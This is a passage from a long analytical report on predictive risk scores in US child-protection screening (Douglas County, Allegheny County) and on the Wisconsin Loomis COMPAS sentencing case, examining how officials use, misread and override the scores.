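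Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. They went through the family's records and the new report and came to a view before opening the score. By then, workers often had their own number in mind. One worker guessed 8, then learned that the score was 15. The worker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it wasn't too bad, and decided to "stick with 8". In guessing, workers roughly assumed that the formula gave a high score for a long history and a low score for none, which was broadly right.

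When the score matched the team's view, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned such a score.

Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the 1–20 scale. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. They had some reason to disregard them, because the predicted risk changes only moderately in that range. But the midpoint of the scale does not mean even odds, and an 8 meant a chance of placement of under 5%. A team that was torn over a difficult case saw an 8 and took this low risk as a sign that the prediction was uncertain too. Like the teams in the trial county, the workers discussed only the 1–20 number, not the chance of placement.

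Teams discussed a score most when it clashed with their own view, and nearly all of that discussion was about what was wrong with the score. Some of the workers' objections were sound. They pointed out that the formula did not include the new report, so the score could not reflect a recent divorce or a fresh injury. They screened out one child with a score of 19 because they thought the score came from old concerns that the agency had already investigated. Four times, they justified closing a report by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had already been referred for substance-abuse counselling.

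Workers based other objections on guesses about how the formula weighted different factors. They thought a score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", or that the formula must be especially sensitive to sexual abuse allegations or a death in the family. Nothing on the screen showed whether they were right.

In several remarks, workers wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record affected the score. One expected a high score because of a parent's criminal history, and another explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a drink-driving charge. This mistake is the reverse of double counting, because a worker who believes that the score already includes an arrest may disregard the arrest, although it is new information.

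All the workers had attended a three-hour training session on the tool, which covered the kinds of records it used. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. One compared the materials to research papers that graduate students skim for the introduction and the results. Usually one person in the room could say what the scores meant.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. The score was 16, and one worker then pressed the others to reconsider some cuts on the child that may have come from scratching. In the second, a report of sexual abuse, the team had planned to take no new action because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said they were not comfortable with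 this and messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to suggest a joint investigation.

Teams changed their decisions in two of 207 referrals, or about 1%. The rate would still be low if only some referrals had a score: about 2% if half did, and about 4% if a quarter did. But the count covers only cases in which a team stated a decision, saw the score and then reversed itself aloud. It would leave out cases in which a score made someone read the file more carefully.

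Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions, and took this as further evidence that the scores rarely led workers to reconsider. The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that this inference is weak. Scores and decisions were almost unrelated in that trial too, whether or not teams had access to the tool, yet the teams with access seem to have chosen better. To find out whether a score has an effect, researchers need to compare teams that see it with teams that do not.

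Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-wrote the transcript study, compared teams with and without access to the score in a larger randomised trial in Douglas County. According to Eiermann and colleagues, teams with access were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. This fits the transcripts, in which teams changed two decisions, both towards more action after a high score. Grimon and Mills report that the trial also found a small reduction in discussion time.

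The trial couldn't establish whether showing the score made children safer. COVID-19 disrupted it, and it randomised teams and days instead of families, so a family could have its score hidden one month and visible the next. If the odds were even each time, a family reported three times would have a seven-in-eight chance of being discussed with its score visible at least once. That would leave few repeatedly reported families whose scores had always been hidden to serve as a comparison group.

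### Mornings with a score and afternoons without

A third county, in an unnamed western state, introduced a tool of the same kind in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the score could appear only in morning screening sessions, which accidentally allowed a comparison between sessions with and without it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this comparison to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child on each referral. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre builds these tools.

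Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects. Teams with access to the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals and were more likely to send low-risk cases to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. The effects appeared mostly in the early months and then faded, even though teams were opening the score more and more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the workers may have learned from the tool or learned to disregard it. The predictions may also have become less accurate as the effects of the pandemic wore off.

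The study's design is weaker than it first appears. Haim and Vaithianathan describe it as a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in afternoon decisions from the change in morning decisions:

effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

After the tool arrived, teams screened in 48% of referrals in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, a gap of 11 percentage points. If the gap was also 11 points before, the tool had no effect on the overall rate, but if it was 15 points, the tool cut morning investigations by 4 points. The earlier gap is unknown because the county's timestamps were unreliable, and the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions before December 2021. They admit near the end of the paper that this ruled out a standard comparison of the gap before and after the tool arrived. Instead, they adjusted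 for the supervisor and the date, which helps only if those adjustments capture whatever else made mornings different.

The results also conflict. The paper's summary gives fewer investigations of low-risk referrals as the main effect. That effect appears in the analysis that compares referrals by whether the team used the score, which is a doubtful comparison because teams chose when to open it. Comparing referrals by whether the score was available avoids this problem. In that analysis, the low-risk effect disappears, and the clearest result is a relative increase in investigations of high-risk referrals, although according to the summary there was no such increase. In one table, new reports within two years are 3 points less common after a team used the score, and in another they are 5 points more common. Any single figure from this study is therefore weak evidence.

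The screen coloured each score from green to red, but the county did not tell teams to act on the colours. Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals whose predicted probabilities fell just on either side of each colour boundary, where the actual risk is nearly the same. Teams were more likely to screen in a referral, and to order a formal investigation, when it fell just inside the red band. The other boundaries made no difference or, in one case, had the opposite effect, so the result might be chance and deserves a follow-up. If it is real, some officials were responding to a colour that gave them almost no new information.

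Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that agencies could consider stronger measures, such as having teams screen in high-scoring referrals by default unless they write down a reason not to. However, one of them designed the tool, and Grimon and Mills's simulation gives some reason to doubt the recommendation.

### Why similar tools gave different results

| Study | Comparison | Main result | Role of the tool's designers |
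|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Households with visible or hidden scores | Less harm in hospital records, same number of investigations | Supplied scores and random assignments |
| Eiermann and colleagues | None; transcripts of 207 discussions, some with scores | Two changed decisions | No authors involved |
| Douglas County trial | Teams and days with or without scores | Slightly more high-risk cases screened in; effect on children unclear | No authors involved |
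| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon sessions | Small, inconsistent effects that faded | Co-author |

The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The only study that found a clear benefit was the only one that used hospital records. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at how many families the teams investigated, or at whether high scores led to more investigations, they would have reported that the tool did almost nothing. The other two counties might have had a similar unmeasured benefit, or none at all.

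The order in which teams see the score and discuss the case may also matter. In the trial county, teams saw the score before they discussed what to do. In Douglas County, they were instructed to reach an assessment first, so they already had a position to defend when they opened the score. If the score works by directing attention, teams need to see it while they are still deciding what to pay attention to, though an agency might prefer the Douglas County order because it protects independent judgment. The effect of the order remains a guess because no study has compared the two, though a test would be cheap.

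Workers in the trial county also seem to have understood their tool better. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk. The Douglas recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, when some workers did not know which records it used.

Scores can have a different effect later in a case. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation of the scores that supervisors receive in Northampton County, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later maltreatment reports. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors seem to have acted on high scores.

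That result does not hold everywhere either. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties adopted tools used during investigations. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% overall but rose among high-risk children, and the tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment. The effects varied between counties. The most common tool flags any child with a predicted risk above 50%, and a supervisor usually then reviews the file, so the tool's effect includes the effect of the extra review as well as that of the score.

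Finally, chance could account for some of the difference. An effect with a p-value of 0.046 often shrinks when someone repeats the study, and the Douglas trial was too small to detect a benefit of the size that Grimon and Mills found.

### What an explanation might have changed

All three Colorado and western-county comparisons tested a score without an explanation against no score, so an agency can't learn from them whether adding reasons would help, do nothing or make things worse.

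The Douglas transcripts at least show which mistakes an explanation could have corrected. A line on the screen saying that the formula leaves out criminal records would have corrected the belief about them, and a more prominent percentage would have cleared up the confusion over middle scores. Both would explain the tool in general. Only an explanation of the particular score could confirm or refute the guess that alcohol had inflated it. In some disputes, neither kind of explanation would have settled the matter. One team, weighing facts that the formula didn't contain, closed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, partly because the child did get soap, if only in small pieces.

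Showing reasons with the scores could also have done harm in the trial county. If the benefit came from moving the team's attention away from old records, a list of the old records behind each score might have moved it back. But a team that could see a score of 17 came mostly from reports about a stepfather would know to ask whether he still lived with the family. Both effects are plausible, and Grimon and Mills suggest future research on how predictions are explained and presented.

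A trial to settle whether reasons help would have to be large. If reasons added half as much benefit as the score seems to have had, the effect would be 0.025 standard deviations on the harm index. To detect that with the same borderline p-value, researchers would need about four times as many children as the Colorado trial enrolled, or nearly 19,000. At that trial's pace, a single county would take between five and six years to enroll them.

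## Allegheny County: hotline workers who infer the reasons

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its risk score in August 2016, before any other US child-protection agency used a tool of this kind. The county never assigned the score at random, so the evidence on its effects is weaker than that from the Colorado trial. But researchers have closely studied the county's hotline workers, both during a software fault that showed them wrong scores and as they tried to work out for themselves what made a score high.

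### The tool since 2016

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it, which is about a fifth of all reports. The county can choose whether to investigate the others, which may concern neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. A screener takes the call, looks up everyone named in it, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides. The office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Before the county had the tool, screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

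The first version of the tool used one model to predict repeat reports and another to predict placement in foster care. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, explain that the screen showed only the highest score that either model gave any child on the report. A screener who saw a 17 could not tell from the number which event it predicted or which child it described. In late 2018, the builders dropped the repeat-report model, stopped using public benefits records, and added birth records and the broad type of the current allegation. They updated the formula again in 2019, when the available data changed.

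By 2024, screeners no longer saw a number for every family:

| Case | What the screen shows | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18–20, and at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| Score of 1–12, and every child aged seven or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Close |
| Any other case | A number from 1 to 20 | None |

Supervisors can override either default. This display shows no difference between a score of 18 and a score of 20. Many of the numbers it does show are in the middle of the range, and Eiermann and colleagues found that workers in Douglas County mostly disregarded such scores. In October 2026, Allegheny County's web page on the tool still described it as in use.

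Officials changed their decisions when the tool arrived. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. The county still investigated about 45% of the referrals it had a choice about, but it investigated more of the highest-risk ones and fewer of the low- and moderate-risk ones. Grimon and Mills found no such shift in Colorado, where teams had no default to follow. Allegheny's default may explain the difference, although supervisors there overrode it in a fifth to a third of cases, depending on how each study counted.

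### Wrong scores on the screen

During the tool's first years, the software miscalculated some of the formula's inputs. When it looked up a family in the county's live database, it sometimes received a zero for a value that was not zero, so a child with three earlier reports could be scored as having none. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low.

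De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained scores recalculated from corrected inputs, so they could compare the score displayed for each referral with the correct one. They grouped referrals with similar displayed scores by whether the correct score was higher, lower or the same. If screeners had relied on the displayed score alone, they would have screened in about the same share of each group.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
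|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All referrals that the screen flagged for investigation | 66% |
| Referrals that the screen flagged by mistake | 57% |

Officials were therefore less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They corrected better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they screened in noticeably fewer cases only at the top of the scale.

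They could do this because the fault affected the formula's inputs but not the records. A screener who opened the family's file would still find the three earlier reports. Screeners had also heard the caller's account, and many had learned the job before there was a score.

The study does not show that the screeners spotted the errors. According to Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the screeners did not know about the fault. Someone who read the file and paid little attention to the score would produce the same pattern, because the correct score is largely a summary of the file. For example, a screener who read about an earlier stay in foster care might send an investigator without suspecting that the software had recorded the stay as a zero.

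Some evidence suggests that these decisions were good. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators had not seen the scores, so the scores could not have swayed them directly. But they could learn about the same family history, so this check is only partly independent.

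Two results are hard to reconcile. Among referrals that should have been flagged for investigation, officials screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% afterwards, with a sharp jump in the first month. If the displayed score made no difference to these cases, something else about the tool's arrival must have caused the rise. Perhaps screeners read the records more carefully once they knew that a tool would score the referrals. Very large errors may also have been too rare to give a reliable estimate.

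Officials often made up for the fault in individual cases, but it persisted for well over a year. Cheng and Chouldechova say it ended in February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, while Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct from the start of 2018. A screener who thought a score was strangely low had no list of inputs to check against the file.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two ways showing the inputs could have changed this. Screeners might have noticed an input listed as zero when they knew it was not, and reported it. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file, which would have left them more exposed to the errors. Both could easily happen in the same office, so the list might help the county find a broken tool sooner but make some decisions worse until then.

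De-Arteaga and colleagues also wondered whether workers who had never done the job without a score would handle wrong scores as well. To examine this, Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it, with newer ones. Senior screeners were more likely to recommend an investigation in similar cases with the same displayed score, and newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. But the researchers found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for wrong scores.

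This result is encouraging, but the newer screeners still worked beside experienced colleagues and sent their recommendations to supervisors, most of whom had done the job without the tool. We cannot tell from this result how an office would cope if nobody there had worked without a score.

### Guessing at the formula

In July 2021, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's hotline. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) reports that most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, although it was nearly five years old. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. The county had published long technical documents online but deliberately told its workers little, because the designers feared that workers would enter data to produce the score they wanted.

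Workers tried to infer the reasons for the scores themselves. Screeners used to look through a family's records and informally "gamble on what this score's gonna be". They discussed surprising scores across their cubicles. Some also ran the tool twice, once without a relative on the report and once with them, to see how much the score changed. This is a makeshift but reasonable way to explain a score. If it rises from 12 to 17 when a screener adds the father, his records account for the difference. But screeners could test only a few changes this way, because the tool took its data from the saved referral, and changing much of it would have made the record less accurate.

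Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' beliefs with the published formula:

| Belief among workers | The formula in use |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a higher number of children lowers it |
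| Welfare records raise the score | The formula stopped using them in 2018 |
| Use of public mental-health services raises the score | Substance-abuse records raise it slightly; records of neurotic disorders lower it slightly |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Its broad type has counted since 2018 |

Most of the hotline workers' guesses about which facts affected the risk score were right. Kawakami and colleagues could not establish whether the workers knew how much each fact affected it, which is harder to learn from experience.

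The mistaken belief about the allegation is the most worrying because it leads directly to double counting. One screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then reran an earlier truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and the score went up. A line of text on the screen could correct this belief, and also the one about criminal records in Douglas County.

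Other guesses helped workers use what they knew. One child's score seemed high mainly because the father's records had gone into the formula by mistake. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the default. Workers also discounted high scores that seemed to come from parents in a custody dispute repeatedly reporting each other. In these cases they had correctly identified a fact that raises scores and had good reason to think it meant less than usual for that family. But the same reasoning can go wrong when something else is raising the score. One screener admitted that colleagues "constantly" assumed a single factor was behind a score.

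Keeping the formula from workers did not stop them from adjusting what they entered, either. One worker, who correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score, was wary of going "super crazy on allegations" for fear of raising it unfairly. The county was reasonably concerned about manipulation, but withholding the formula left workers to adjust the data based on guesses.

Some workers lost confidence in the tool altogether. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change to the family's data. A screener compared using the tool to "religious faith". Another wanted to see the "top three things influencing the score", partly so the tool would feel less like an instruction.

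Workers also followed scores they did not believe. County analysts held monthly meetings about how often the office overrode the default to investigate, and some workers thought there was an unspoken limit on overrides. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers also had to justify each override in writing, which supervisors found tedious, and they suspected that nobody read the justifications. When workers did get replies to their comments on the tool, they often felt that the replies only explained why the score was right. Following a score is therefore weak evidence that an official trusts it.

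The lack of reasons also affected other staff. A supervisor who screened in a family under this pressure could not easily justify the decision to the caseworker who had to visit, because caseworkers do not see the score. Some workers wanted the tool to help them explain their decisions to the people affected.

These accounts come from thirteen people in one office, so they don't show how often any of this changed a decision. But the department did not dispute them in its 2024 review. It planned a training module for new staff on how the tool works, feedback on overrides, and possibly separate scores for different outcomes. The training would better explain the tool to workers, but the listed plans do not include explaining each family's score.

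### Two comparisons of the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues found that the racial gap in Allegheny workers' decisions was smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared the same decisions with those workers made before they had the tool, and found that the tool reduced the gap, so both findings can be true.

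The figures from Cheng and colleagues show how the findings fit together. They cover only reports that the county could choose to close.

| How the county decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials without a score, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Officials with the score, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
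| Score alone, investigating at 15 or above (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Cheng and colleagues compare the last two rows and find that officials more than halved the gap. Officials closed the cases of 22.3% of all Black children even though their scores were 15 or above, compared with 17.6% of white children. They also investigated 13.1% of Black children and 19.5% of white children whose scores were below 15. (The text of the paper gives 29.5% for that last figure, but its table implies 19.5%.)

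The county has never used the score alone to decide whether to investigate, so the last row describes a hypothetical policy. Cheng and colleagues chose a cut-off of 15 because it would lead to about as many investigations as the county carried out. A cut-off of 15 also produces one of the largest gaps of any they tried, but at every cut-off from 10 to 20, the gap was larger for the score alone than for officials.

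A smaller racial gap does not prove that the officials made better decisions, since an office that tossed a coin for every family would have no gap. Cheng and colleagues found that the score predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did, so some of the reduction may have come from less accurate decisions. They reply that workers are trying to judge something else, mainly whether a child is safe now.

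The workers' accounts suggest that they had reasons for at least some of their departures from the tool's scores. Many thought the tool scored families too high for using public services, which leave records that private therapists do not. Some also took biased reporting into account. One screener described a white fifteen-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported the family.

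Rittenhouse and colleagues used more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020 to compare officials before and after they had the score. The gap between Black and white families was 10.9 percentage points before the tool arrived and fell by 2.0 points afterward. The first two rows of the table, from the other study, show a similar drop of 2.3 points between officials without the score and officials with it.

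Their larger figures come from comparing families with the same score. Among these families, the gap fell by 2.7 points, or 46%. In the highest band, it fell by 8.8 points, or 83%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites this result prominently. Officials closed much of this gap by investigating more high-risk white families, probably because investigation was the default for such scores.

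Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the hotline. The same-score figures also depend on the score meaning the same thing for Black and white families. It may not, since the tool's builders found that high scores were less strongly linked to hospital visits for injuries among Black children. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that the gap between Black and white families with the same displayed score disappeared once they accounted for the software fault and other features of the cases.

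A narrower gap also need not mean that fewer Black families face an investigation. In the table, the share of Black children whom officials screened in rose by about 9 points after the tool arrived, and the share of white children rose by nearly 12. (De-Arteaga and colleagues, who counted a somewhat different set of referrals, found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children.)

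Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that the racial gap in removals from home among investigated families fell by about 3 percentage points. Their estimates imply that removals of white children rose by about that much while removals of Black children hardly changed. This was an improvement if the county had been missing white children in danger, but if it had been removing too many Black children, the smaller gap did not help them. Rittenhouse and colleagues take no position on whether families were better off.

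### Did the tool make children safer?

The county commissioned two outside evaluations of the first version. Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm, studied how the hotline adopted it, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, studied the results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the 2019 evaluation found that the county became more accurate in choosing which reports to investigate but may have become slightly less accurate in choosing which to close. It also found that the racial gap in investigations shrank, though the racial gap in accuracy may have grown.

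Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated the later version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*. They compared about 31,000 children from before the county had any score with about 20,000 from late 2019 onwards. They also tracked abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. If an outcome changed just as much after abuse reports, the tool probably did not cause the change.

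Two of the main results fail this test. The share of investigated families that the county accepted for services fell by 20% among those whose reports the tool had scored for a decision, but also by 18% among those reported for abuse. Removals within 180 days fell by 33% in both groups. The department's 2024 review still lists the narrower racial gap in removals found in this evaluation among the effects of child-welfare algorithms.

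The results for closed reports are more promising. Among children whose reports the county closed without a visit, the share who had another report within 180 days that led to services fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41%. There was no similar fall after abuse reports, but the county investigates all of those, so they are a poor comparison for families that it decided not to visit. The pandemic also closed schools partway through the period, and a child who does not see a teacher is less likely to be reported. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for the pandemic but doubt that they removed its full effect, and they conclude only that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements.

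Both evaluations relied on the agency's own records of reports, services and removals. Unlike Grimon and Mills, who used hospital data, neither tested whether the tool reduced injuries. In 2024, nearly eight years after the launch, the department's review still listed an evaluation of the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

### What parents can find out

Investigators in Allegheny County do not see a family's score, so they cannot answer a parent who asks about it. The department's 2024 review describes no way for parents to learn their score or correct a record that went into it. The county's public documents explain the tool but not any particular family's score.

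Critics have asked for more than access to scores. The department summarises a study in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, discussed the tool in seven groups. They feared that it would widen surveillance of families and reproduce racism. They wanted the county to leave demographic data and postcodes out of the tool, give affected families more say, and spend the money on families instead. According to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, the American Civil Liberties Union analysed the tool's data and found that the tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents.

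The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that the concerns in the discussion groups "did not appear justified". It noted that participants had not seen the evidence of smaller racial gaps and that some of their complaints were about child protection in general. On poverty, it wrote in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), as quoted by Cheng and colleagues, that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without benefits.

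These replies address what the tool does on average. They neither help a parent whose own record is wrong nor answer the request for a say in how the county uses the tool.

Letting parents check their records would catch some errors that officials miss. A mother would notice if the county had wrongly counted the records of a father who has no contact with her child, whereas a screener might never find out. But most of the wrong scores during the software fault were too low, and a parent has little reason to complain about a score that makes an investigation less likely. The county would have to find those errors itself, and they could leave a child in danger.

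## The Loomis case in Wisconsin: sentencing with a secret formula

Eric Loomis had a copy of his risk score, which parents in Allegheny County do not get. He did not have the formula, because the company that sold the tool treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 he asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that nobody can challenge a number without knowing how it was made. He lost, and the case became the standard reference for arguments about secret formulas in court.

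The court's main opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) sets out the facts. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to consider them when choosing a sentence.

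Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County ordered a pre-sentence report. It came with a printout from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Three bars on the printout, each on a scale of 1 to 10, showed a high risk of misconduct before trial, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the scores were factors in determining the appropriate sentence.

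Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. He also did not believe Loomis's account of the shooting and counted the read-in charges against him. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

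Loomis then asked for a new hearing and called an expert witness, David Thompson. Thompson testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne answered that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

### What the company discloses

Jackson (2016), in *Responses to Study Committee's Questions*, described the tool to Wisconsin legislators on behalf of the state's corrections department. The main form has 137 questions in three parts: the official criminal record, an interview, and a questionnaire about the person's life and views. The software uses the answers to score risk scales and a larger set of "needs" scales, such as substance abuse and employment, which staff use to plan treatment.

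Most of the 137 answers do not affect the risk scores. In a 2018 statement, equivant said that its risk model has only six inputs and that the other questions measure needs. The company has also published the general form of its violence scale, in a guide for practitioners:

violence total = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

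The company that makes COMPAS keeps the weights, w₁ to w₅, secret. A defendant can learn from the equation that being young raises the score, but not whether being ten years younger counts for more than an extra violent offence.

The software then ranks the total against the totals of a "norm group" of other offenders and reports which tenth it falls in. The score therefore shows how a person ranks within that group, not how likely they are to reoffend. Changing the norm group can change the score even when nothing about the person has changed. For example, a total higher than 65% of those in one group would score 7, but if it were higher than 75% of those in another group, it would score 8 there. COMPAS labels scores from 8 to 10 as high.

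In January 2016, six months before the ruling, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections changed the group with which COMPAS compared people. According to the department's *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), it had been using offenders from six other states and switched to its own records, with a norm group of 76,776 assessments for the main forms. It expected the scores to shift only slightly.

A judge could also misread what a high score predicts. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the general scale predicts any arrest within two years, including one for a misdemeanour. A judge who sees a tall bar marked "recidivism" may well think it predicts a more serious offence.

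### The court's reasoning

Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had ruled for a man whose death sentence was based partly on a report his lawyers never saw. Wisconsin's courts had applied the same principle to ordinary pre-sentence reports. Loomis said the secret weights were also undisclosed information.

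Bradley rejected the comparison. Horne and Loomis had the same printout, so Horne had seen nothing that Loomis had not. According to the company's guide, the scores came largely from criminal history, and Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check those answers, and he could dispute the scores themselves by pointing to other facts that suggested they were wrong.

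This shows that the hearing was not lopsided in the way Gardner's was, but neither side knew the weights. Checking the answers can reveal a wrong entry but not a badly chosen weight, and a defendant who points to other facts cannot show whether the score already includes them.

Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS describes groups, while the law entitled him to a sentence that fitted him as an individual. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the sentence, but it thought a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more complete information. It noted that the corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

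His third argument concerned gender. Loomis believed the formula counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with men and women with women. The department's January memo describes separate norm groups for each sex, which supports the state's account, although the formula itself could also use gender. The formula's secrecy made this dispute hard to settle, and the court ruled without settling it. It held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender.

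Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason, even though Abrahamson thought the court "needed all the help it could get."

### What a score may not decide

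Under the ruling, a judge may use a COMPAS score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and set the terms of supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it.

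These limits are hard to apply together. Suppose two people face prison for the same crime, and a judge sends the one with the low score to a treatment programme instead. The other goes to prison because their score was not low. The court allows the first use of the score and forbids the second, but both are part of the same decision. In Loomis's own case, Horne cited the score when ruling out probation, which is a decision about prison. *COMPAS*, a set of training slides from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

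A deeper problem with requiring independent support is that the other grounds for a sentence may not be independent of the score. Two of Horne's other grounds were Loomis's criminal history and his record under supervision, and COMPAS computes its scores largely from such records. Horne said the score "reinforced" his assessment, but a judge who weighs Loomis's twelve arrests and then a score that already includes them is counting the arrests twice.

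A score can still help a judge weigh a record correctly, but only if the judge knows how often people with the same score are rearrested, which the bar chart does not show.

### One wrong answer

The ruling assumes that a person who can check the answers can protect himself against errors. The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, is a good test of this assumption. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case in *Code of Silence*, a 2017 article in *Washington Monthly*.

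A parole board refused to release Rodríguez in 2016 despite his strong record of rehabilitation. His COMPAS score was high. When he went through the form, he found that an official had wrongly answered yes to a question about whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although his recent record was clean.

Rodríguez had the access that the Wisconsin court thought sufficient. He could see the answer, say that it was wrong and point to his prison file, but he couldn't show that the mistake mattered because he didn't know how much weight the answer carried. Officials could treat the mistake as having little effect on his score. After comparing his form with those of other prisoners, he suspected that this one answer had raised his score a great deal. He won parole at a later hearing.

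On the invented scale, how much Family B gains from correcting a mistake depends on the weight of the entry. Correcting a mistaken jail entry would cut the family's risk from 14% to about 6%, while correcting a mistaken foster-care entry would cut it to under 2%, though the two mistakes look alike to the family.

An official could have settled Rodríguez's dispute without the whole formula by changing the one answer, running the software again and telling him the new score. Allegheny's screeners do something similar when they run their tool with and without a relative. Rerunning the software would show how much the disputed answer affected the score and reveal very little about the company's formula, but the *Loomis* ruling doesn't require a rerun.

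### What outsiders found

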